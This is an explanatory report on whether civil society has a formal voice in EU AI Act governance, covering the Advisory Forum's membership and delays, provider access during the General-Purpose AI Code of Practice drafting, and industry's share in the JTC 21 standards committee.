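# Should civil society have a formal voice in EU AI Act governance bodies?

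## What formal role does the AI Act give civil society, and how has it worked so far?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets heavier duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company or other body that develops a model or system and places it on the market.

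Much of the AI Act is general. Its practical meaning comes from guidelines published by the European Commission (the EU's executive), codes of practice, and technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Non-profit groups complain that industry dominates this later stage of rule-making: in the Advisory Forum (the Act's stakeholder body), in the drafting of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and in the committee that writes the standards. In this debate, civil society means organisations that speak for non-commercial interests, namely digital rights groups, consumer bodies, trade unions and AI safety non-profits. They have a formal voice where a law or a body's rules of procedure provide for one.

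### The four governance bodies

The AI Office, part of the Commission, implements the Act and supervises general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it has shared enforcement with national authorities. Its staff are officials, so it has no seats for outsiders.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 65*, the AI Board has one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it, and the AI Office attends without voting. The rules of procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) give each state one vote. Members try for consensus and otherwise decide by simple majority. The AI Office still has plenty of influence over the proceedings, since it drafts the agenda and chairs the sub-groups. The Board is itself an advisory body, so its members vote only on advice, but that advice can matter a good deal. For example, the Board-endorsed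 documents that the European Commission publishes include an assessment that the General-Purpose AI Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply.

The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise mainly on general-purpose models, specifically how to evaluate and classify them and which ones pose systemic risks. The European Commission asked applicants for a doctorate or equivalent experience and for independence from any AI provider. Panel members can also alert the AI Office to emerging risks. They sit as individuals, so companies and campaign groups have no seats of their own.

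The Advisory Forum is the only one of the four bodies in which civil society organisations hold seats in their own name, alongside companies, start-ups and universities. Its members advise the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act but make no binding decisions.

### Degrees of formal voice

A formal voice can be weak or strong, and the Act's bodies offer different strengths of it.

| Degree | What it allows | Where civil society has it |
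|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Written comments on a draft | Public consultations, open to anyone |
| Advisory seat | Regular meetings with officials and a share in joint opinions | Advisory Forum |
| Observer status | Presence and speech among the voting members | AI Board sub-groups, by invitation; Board meetings, if the AI Office grants it |
| Vote | A share in the decision | Within the Forum only; none on the AI Board |

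Consultations are frequent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a bulletin of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes one, open until 15 January 2027, on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some organisations must complete before they use a high-risk system. Earlier, BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, commented on amendments to the Act in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Officials decide when to consult, and respondents comment on a draft that officials have already written.

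A duty to consult a particular body is worth more, because the Commission is not allowed to skip it. Under Articles 40 and 41, the Commission must consult the Forum, among other stakeholders, when it prepares a standardisation request (its formal order to the standards bodies) and when it drafts common specifications, which are fallback requirements it can write itself (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Forum could not use this right for the request that governs current work on high-risk systems, because the Commission issued that request in 2025, before the Forum had any members.

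Observer status lets outsiders attend member states' deliberations. Under Article 65(6), Forum representatives "may be invited" as observers to the AI Board's sub-groups, or to specific meetings of them, "where appropriate". Forum members therefore cannot insist on attending. The clause directly follows the Board's power to create additional sub-groups, so it is slightly unclear whether it also covers the two permanent ones, where the national authorities for market surveillance and for the approval of certifiers meet.

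The Board's 2024 rules contain another, less noticed route. With the agreement of the Commission's services and the Board, the AI Office may grant an organisation observer status for single meetings or for a set period. Observers may join the discussion but not vote, and the chair may exclude them from an agenda item or the whole meeting if members ask. Under these rules, a consumer group or trade union could already observe the Board without a change to the Act. However, the observers that the Commission names are all public bodies: the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's own privacy watchdog), Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026 and will apply them from its next meeting, expected in early March. The Commission singled out one change, an elected chair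 with a two-year term.

### Article 67, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 67* gives the full text of the article that creates the Forum. Paragraph 1 tasks the Forum with providing technical expertise, advising the Board and the Commission, and contributing to their work under the Act.

Civil society groups rely on paragraph 2, which requires the membership to be a "balanced selection of stakeholders", including industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and academia. The membership must also be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial part, between SMEs and other companies. The paragraph sets no percentages, does not require equal numbers for each named group, and does not reserve a share for civil society separate from academia.

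Under paragraph 3 the Commission appoints the members from among stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI". The Commission therefore chooses its own advisers, and neither the European Parliament nor civil society has a right to nominate anyone. The expertise test fits a little awkwardly with balanced interests, since a group may know a lot about discrimination but less about software. The Commission does not seem to have applied the test narrowly. In *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026), ERGO Network, a network of Roma organisations, announced that it was the only Roma group to get a seat. It argues that regulators may miss some of the most serious harms, or treat them as purely technical problems, if people who already face discrimination have no seat.

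Members serve for two years (paragraph 4), and the Commission treats the term as renewable once. Paragraph 5 adds five permanent members: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The forum's strongest right is to be consulted about standards, and standards bodies hold three of its five permanent seats. No civil society organisation has a permanent seat, though the FRA's remit overlaps with the concerns of rights groups.

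Under paragraph 6, the Forum's members draw up their own rules of procedure and elect two co-chairs, again taking the balance of interests into account. They must meet at least twice a year and may invite experts and other stakeholders (paragraph 7).

The strictest limit on the Forum is in Article 67(8), which lets members draw up opinions, recommendations and other written advice "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article does not expressly allow them to issue opinions on their own initiative, as the AI Board may under its own rules. It also does not require the Commission to answer or follow their opinions.

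The last two paragraphs leave members some room to act on their own initiative. They may set up sub-groups to examine specific questions (paragraph 9), and they must write a public annual report on the Forum's activities (paragraph 10), even if the Commission has asked them for nothing that year. They could use the report to record a disagreement or to list the subjects on which nobody sought their view, though the companies and campaigners among them might not agree on such a passage.

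### A slow start

The Commission opened the call for members on 17 July 2025 and closed it on 14 September, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). Members are unpaid. *Art. 67 AI Act*, an annotated text by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives 2 August 2025 as the date the article began to apply, so the Forum had a legal basis before the call closed. It then had no members for another eight and a half months.

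On 29 April 2026 a group of organisations and researchers protested in a letter to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal conditions for civil society, coordinated the letter, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, publicised it. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* lists 30 organisations, including Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC and the European Public Service Union, and five individuals, although ECNL later put the total at more than 35.

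The signatories welcomed the AI Office's ad hoc consultations with public interest groups. But they objected that ad hoc contact favours those who already have networks, institutional knowledge and an office near Brussels, and works against groups close to the people whom AI systems harm. They also said that funding for non-profits and many academics is uncertain, and that without a timetable they could not plan staff time for the Forum. They valued the Forum as a place where each side would hear the others' positions. They asked the AI Office to prioritise the Forum, publish a timeline, and support civil society participation outside the Forum too.

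According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), civil society in the meantime missed the guidelines on prohibited uses and on high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus was discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives, without robust consultation of civil society, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). Member states continued to meet in the AI Board, which held four meetings between the close of the call and the Forum's first meeting. At one of them, the chairs of the working groups on a code of practice presented its second draft, as recorded in the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

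It is hard to judge how much civil society groups lost because the Forum did not exist in the autumn of 2025. Its members could have given a formal opinion on the Omnibus only if the Commission or the Board had requested one, and groups could still respond to the public consultation, as BEUC did. But they lost the regular meetings, the chance to question officials in front of companies, and the possibility of being asked for an opinion. The Omnibus amendments are now law, so it is too late for the Forum to influence them.

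The signatories wrote that they had asked the AI Office about the timeline several times and had not received sufficient information. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the 1 June press release that announced the appointments, does not explain the delay. The volume of work may account for some of it, since the Commission had to sort more than 700 applications and consider gender, geography and sector as well as the balance of interests. The same press release announced the Scientific Panel, for which applications had also closed on 14 September. Independent experts therefore waited as long as campaign groups did, which is evidence against the Commission deliberately delaying the stakeholder body in particular.

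The Forum held its first meeting on 19 June 2026. Its members elected co-chairs and adopted rules of procedure only at the second meeting, on 16 November, fourteen months after the call closed.

### Who holds the 174 seats

The Commission appointed 174 members. The five permanent members are additional (FRA, 2026), for a total of 179.

ECNL counts 36 of the 174 (20.7 per cent) as representatives of organisations registered as non-profit, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that work for rights and the public interest. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. It does not require equal shares for civil society, industry, start-ups and academia, or require civil society to match all commercial members together. A fifth would fall slightly short of the first standard and far short of the second. The number of registered non-profits is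 a poor measure of the balance Article 67 does require, because it can overstate the non-commercial share in some ways and understate it in others.

Academics are also non-commercial, but they may not be included in a count of non-profits. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) reports a seat for a university institute, and Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports one for a professor of engineering. If "balanced" means half and half, non-commercial members would need 87 of the 174 seats. Non-profits hold 36, so universities, public research institutes and similar members would need another 51. That is possible, but it is more than a third of the remaining 138 seats.

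Conversely, a non-profit can serve commercial interests. Trade associations do not usually distribute profits, yet they exist to represent companies that do, and several have seats. Brejlová's article for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, names DigitalEurope (the technology industry), BDI (German industry) and ACEA (carmakers), along with the Czech AI association, whose chairman told readers that he would represent its members. The European AI Forum, a network of AI associations, likewise reports in its *EAIF newsletter* (2026) that members of the network have joined. If any such body is among ECNL's 36, the civil society share is below a fifth, and each one adds one to the number of academic seats needed for parity.

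Some members are hard to place on either side. TECNALIA, a Spanish applied research centre, has one person on the Forum and another on the Scientific Panel (TECNALIA, 2026). Whether its interests are commercial depends on how one weighs its research mission against its work for companies.

The publicly named members are varied. According to Brejlová, the commercial members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and manufacturers such as Bosch and Philips. Canada's National Research Council is an observer. The civil society members include ECNL, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, ERGO Network, the digital policy think tank Open Future (2026) and the Dutch group ALLAI (2026), which promotes responsible AI. The European Commission refers readers to its Register of Commission Expert Groups for the membership, but neither its page on the Forum nor its press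 release divides the 174 into commercial and non-commercial. Since that division is the legal test, the Commission could settle much of the argument by publishing one and explaining how it classified the doubtful cases.

### The first rules and the first topics

The influence non-profits get from their 36 seats depends on how the Forum makes decisions. If every appointed member has an equal vote and a simple majority is enough, an opinion needs 88 votes to pass, so the non-profits would need support from 52 other members. If the Forum works by consensus, the non-profits, who make up about a fifth of the members, could delay a text or bargain over it if they were united. Even if the full Forum is balanced, companies could be overrepresented in its sub-groups if they can spare staff for unpaid work and non-profits cannot. ECNL had raised voting and the make-up of working groups as open questions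 in July, and had sent the Commission recommendations for the Forum's rules on behalf of human rights groups and public interest researchers.

The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members adopted the rules, which it describes as "a clear framework for its functioning and for its decision-making process". It gives no voting threshold or rule on who may join a sub-group.

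The choice of co-chairs follows the balance between commercial and non-commercial interests in Article 67. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. Civil society therefore has parity among the co-chairs, whatever its share of the seats.

The AI Office proposed possible subjects for advice at the Forum's November meeting, as one would expect, since the Forum's opinions depend on a request. Members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups, along with the Forum's future work. AI companions and agents are both current issues on which rights groups and consumer bodies have plenty to contribute.

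Two days later Lázaro Cabrera presented the Forum to the AI Board. CDT Europe was one of the 30 organisations that signed the April letter.

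## Did AI companies have better access than civil society when the Code of Practice was drafted?

The Commission had not yet appointed the Advisory Forum when experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Civil society's part in the drafting therefore depended on Article 56 of the Act and on how the AI Office chose to apply it.

Under Article 56(3) of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice". Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and the rest of industry "may support the process". Most companies, including "downstream" providers that build products on other companies' models, therefore have the same lesser standing as a consumer group. The wording on civil society is weaker still in Recital 116, part of the Act's explanatory preamble,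 under which the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" such organisations. Neither provision obliges the AI Office to invite anyone, even providers, so it could lawfully have worked with model developers alone or given everyone the same role.

### How the experts drafted the Code

The Code matters even though signing it is voluntary. The European Commission told providers that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

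In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, and they could not have financial interests in the matter. They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessment of systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), technical measures against those risks, and governance within companies.

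The European Commission planned a kick-off plenary and three online drafting rounds. During the rounds, participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs issued drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

About 400 organisations took part in the drafting. More than 1,000 stakeholders had expressed interest, and press reports usually mention about 1,000 participants.

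### Who met the chairs

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl published an investigation into the drafting of the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on policy, and some of their sources spoke anonymously. But other sources gave their names, and much of the detail is specific enough that the AI Office could refute it if it were wrong.

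Model providers had dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. The reported list of invitees included 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and European developers such as Mistral AI. The US companies made up nearly half of the list, which implies that a little over 30 providers were invited, fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations.

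The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. According to the investigators' sources, they did not receive the minutes either, despite a commitment to share them. In the meetings they could attend, they submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for one another's questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said participants had no chat function and could react to speakers only with emojis.

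Voting on questions could have helped civil society, since providers were a small minority. But groups need to know who their allies are to vote together. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

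Participants also complained of short deadlines, some of which fell before they had seen the document they were supposed to discuss. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. Companies with large policy teams can handle such disruption more easily than the many non-profits that relied on one or two people to follow the entire process.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The AI Office held one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told the groups then that only minor changes were still possible.

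The Commission rejects the criticism. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That may be true of the plenaries, working groups and written comments, but it is hard to reconcile with workshops that were only for providers. The Commission would have had a stronger defence if it had relied on Article 56, which expressly allows it to give providers a larger role.

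Access may have become more unequal towards the end of drafting. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a critical article on the companies' lobbying, reports that leading US firms had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Several Members of the European Parliament likewise wrote in July 2025 that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft when Parliament had not. A provider that has seen the last draft can object to specific wording, which is hard for anyone who hasn't seen it.

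The companies that develop general-purpose models had better access than civil society, but other companies mostly did not. European corporations, small businesses and publishers had the same restricted channels as rights groups, and some of the angriest complaints came from people with a commercial stake. The European Writers' Council, whose members make their living from copyright, calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

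### Did better access change the text?

It is harder to show that providers' access altered the Code. The investigators' most detailed example concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers must identify and mitigate. It also had a weaker category of additional risks for consideration. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that discrimination belonged in the weaker category. The chairs moved it there in the third draft. Providers would then have had to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

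The companies got the change they asked for, but that does not show that the workshops caused it. Google and Microsoft made this argument in papers to national governments, which they could have sent without the workshops. The chairs may also have had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models that need attention, so the definition did not force the chairs to demote discrimination. The minutes of the provider workshops might settle the question, which is a good reason to publish them.

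The final Code falls between the second and third drafts. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model could pose, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but only after doing this analysis.

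The copyright rules also moved both towards and away from what companies wanted. Google and Microsoft complained that early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft replaced a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of the model with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final Code has no separate duty to check other people's datasets, a further gain for the companies, but it again requires signatories to prohibit infringing uses, this time in their terms of use. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five copyright measures in the final text, including one to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs when collecting data from the web.

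Both examples are consistent with the view that companies strongly influenced the third draft and that their opponents later won back some of what they had lost. But the examples don't show how much the workshops mattered compared with lobbying in national capitals, pressure from Washington or the chairs' own judgement.

### The case for listening to providers first

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but Corporate Europe Observatory calls its complaint superficial because providers had their own channel. Still, a separate workshop is a reasonable response to the problem Google described, because a few dozen companies would have to carry out every measure in the Code, and their technical objections could easily get lost in a plenary of several hundred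 organisations.

Providers also know which tests a developer can run before release, how long those tests take, and what a published summary would reveal to competitors or attackers. The drafters needed this knowledge because a measure that developers cannot carry out protects no one. In *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister), Google's German subsidiary describes the Code as a source of practical guidance and proven methods for those who develop, deploy and use AI. The argument for consulting providers is strongest on questions of method. It gives them no special authority on whether discrimination is serious enough to be a mandatory risk, and they have an obvious interest in a shorter list of mandatory risks.

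Google and Microsoft also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the drafts went beyond the scope of the AI Act, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". If they were right, the chairs were using a voluntary document to create duties that Parliament and the member states had never agreed to. MEPs made the opposite complaint, that the chairs were narrowing what the legislators had agreed.

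Finally, a voluntary code needs signatories. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break" for the Code's success because it concerns how companies collect training data. Even a civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign.

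This gave providers a bargaining position that no workshop could have given civil society. It was weaker than it looked, because the Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign, and the European Commission advertises less paperwork and more legal certainty for those who do. If the Code had failed, Article 56 would have let the Commission impose common rules of its own. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta, the most hostile company, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign despite the concessions, and the Code went ahead without it.

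### Why some groups left and others stayed

The AI safety organisations were less uniformly critical than the rights groups. Jimmy Farrell of the AI policy think tank Pour Demain said that the design "could be seen as a compromise", since the AI Office had included civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and had given model providers direct access. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was harsher about the politics, saying that the Commission was trying to be friendly to innovation but was disproportionately benefiting Big Tech, and that the Trump administration was pressing the EU not to enforce its rules. The Commission confirmed in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had sent it a letter opposing the Code.

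Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and false information from language models, walked out. An organisation with no vote and no right to a reasoned reply has few other ways to protest. But others feared that leaving would only weaken the Code. One anonymous representative said that groups that stayed allowed the Commission to "rubber stamp" the process, but those that left risked a further drop in the minimum requirements.

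The final text gave safety groups more of what they wanted than it gave rights groups. It kept loss of control and weapons risks on the mandatory list, but not discrimination. Safety groups seem to have had the same channels as other groups that were not in the provider workshops, so better access is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of chairs may matter more. One was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned for years about loss of control. The AI Office alone picked the drafters, and an organisation needs less time in meetings when the drafters already share its concerns.

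By late 2026 these organisations had turned to enforcement. In an open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society, the French centre CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code fully, including through fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about such things as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Finally, they asked for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They did not ask for a seat on a governance body, though outside verification would reduce the advantage providers have from being the only ones who know what their models do.

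### Complaints from Parliament and to the Ombudsman

Parliament also had to object from outside the drafting process, because Article 56 gives it no part in drafting codes. In March 2025 a group of MEPs wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they objected to the drafts for "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text the legislators had agreed, and called this dangerous and undemocratic.

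A second letter followed the final Code in July. *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, names Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak among the signatories. Benifei and McNamara then led the parliamentary working group that monitors how the Commission implements the Act. The MEPs alleged that the Commission had let public transparency measures be removed at the last minute and provisions on risk assessment and mitigation be weakened. They asked how this respected due process when Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes. The monitoring group could question the Commission in public but could not reopen the text.

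Lagodinsky took one point to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, including during development, and he argued that the Code excused them from this when data were missing. The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual elements.

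If the Commission is right, nobody can correct individual clauses at the approval stage, which makes influence during the drafting more important. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry in October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result, a non-binding encouragement to the Commission.

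Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had made an earlier complaint to the Ombudsman in June 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*) about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was already working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which advertises partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included the largest technology companies.

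The ties are real, but there is no evidence that the consultants slanted the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Bias in that last task would do the most damage and be the hardest to notice. No decision on the complaint appears to be public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that were open in spring 2026, including one on technical standards, but not the consultants' case.

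### Who advises on the Code now

Signatories now have a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to ensure the Code is applied consistently. Only providers can sign the Code, so a rights group or trade union cannot join the Taskforce as a signatory.

The Taskforce discusses questions that outsiders know something about. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered how information about how models are used and behave in the real world could help providers and regulators assess systemic risks. Consumer bodies and rights groups collect such information through the complaints they receive. The meeting also covered transparency about web crawling and copyright opt-outs, on which writers had felt shut out a year earlier. The Commission can now ask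 the Advisory Forum for an opinion on such matters but does not have to.

The AI Office has offered civil society a larger role in its next code, on how to mark and disclose AI-generated content. In its call for participants, the European Commission invited civil society organisations, alongside AI providers and academics, to "participate in the drawing-up" of that code, the same wording that Article 56 uses for model providers.

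## Who writes the AI Act's technical standards, and can civil society influence them?

Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC), write the technical standards for high-risk systems, so the Commission has less control over them than it had over the Code. The organisations' members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to work on AI. The Commission sent them a formal request for standards in May 2023, before the legislators had adopted the Act, and amended it in 2025. According to The European Files, the original request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.

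### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but they have a strong reason to. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law the standard covers. Galvagna (2023) explains in *Inclusive AI governance* that a market surveillance authority must then start by assuming the product complies. This makes it harder, though not impossible, to punish the company.

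The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The procedure gives a special place to the Annex III organisations, four EU-funded groups that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. They are named after an annex to the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation.

| Step | Who may speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for a standard | Annex III organisations, the Advisory Forum and others whom the Commission consults | The Commission; CEN and CENELEC then have to accept |
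| 2. Drafting in JTC 21 | Experts from national standards bodies, Annex III representatives, and Commission officials as observers | The experts, by consensus |
| 3. Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | National standards bodies vote on the draft |
| 4. Formal Vote | National standards bodies | National standards bodies |
| 5. Review | Commission officials, including its Joint Research Centre | The Commission |
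| 6. Citation in the Official Journal | Parliament and member states, which may object afterwards | The Commission |

Civil society can speak at the first three steps, and its experts help seek consensus inside JTC 21. But it has no vote on the finished draft, so a consumer group that objects to a clause has to persuade national standards bodies, country by country.

The Commission has no vote either. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21. They explain the Act and comment on drafts but do not write them. However, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which would make the standard far less useful to companies, so the drafters have more reason to listen to its officials than to a trade union.

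CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure in October 2025 because the AI standards were late. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the changes as exceptional. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, gives the details. CEN and CENELEC may now publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the enquiry-stage vote is positive. They also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. Some experts objected, and the JTC 21 chair drew up an implementation plan in response.

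Civil society loses little directly if there is no Formal Vote, since it never had a vote, but it does lose a last chance to lobby the national bodies. The small drafting groups may matter more, because a working group has less room to change a nearly finished text, and a non-profit with one expert may have no one in the drafting group.

For the AI Act, the Commission reviews standards itself instead of relying on the outside consultants it uses elsewhere. In a trial in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope, structure, and how they fitted together. A year later, the Commission had still not cited any standard for the Act.

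### Why a risk management standard affects rights

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants and finds that it gives women slightly lower scores. If the company considers only its own risk of a lawsuit or lost customers, it might decide that the bias is too small or too hard to prove to be worth fixing. Doing nothing is much harder to justify if the company has to consider the risk to the applicants.

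The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. This is good evidence that the Commission's review can catch a serious mismatch, even when civil society has no vote.

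Smaller choices are harder to police, such as how large the gap between men's and women's scores may be and which test the company should use. Galvagna points out that the EU's law on watercraft sets noise limits in decibels, while the proposed AI Act asked for an "appropriate level of accuracy" from a biometric identification system. *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), by BEUC and ANEC, the Annex III organisation for consumers, similarly criticises the proposal for telling developers to examine data for possible biases without defining bias.

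Either the drafters of the standard fill such gaps or each company does. Under the Commission's review checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to see how a standard on bias could do both if the law does not define bias. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, has likewise written that, besides technical choices, CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design high-risk systems.

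In November 2025 the working group on risk management was still dealing with requests to reconsider the clause on the risk management process itself.

### How much of JTC 21 is industry?

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its experts, so outsiders have had to compile their own. Corporate Europe Observatory did so for a January 2025 report and presented its count to the Commission. The Commission later gave the Ombudsman a very different account, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025.

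| | Corporate Europe Observatory's count | Survey cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 143 participants it identified | Questionnaire on diversity in the working groups |
| Companies and consultancies | More than half | No separate figure given |
| Academia | 16% | Part of a combined majority |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of a combined majority |
| Public authorities and independents | No separate figure given | Part of a combined majority |

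The Commission's "more than half" covers civil society, public authorities, academics and independents, so the civil society share could still be 9 per cent. On Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, civil society and academia make up a quarter of the participants, so for the Commission to be right, public authorities and independents would have to make up more than another quarter. They might, especially if the "independents" include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory seems to have counted with companies. Both claims could then be true, and the disagreement would be about whether a consultant with corporate clients is independent.

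The two counts may also cover different people. In January 2025 the Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered, so the campaigners' list was incomplete, and the questionnaire covered only those who answered it. In the same reply the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The committee is unlikely to have changed so much in the two months before the questionnaire went out, so the later figure probably reflects different categories or an uneven response.

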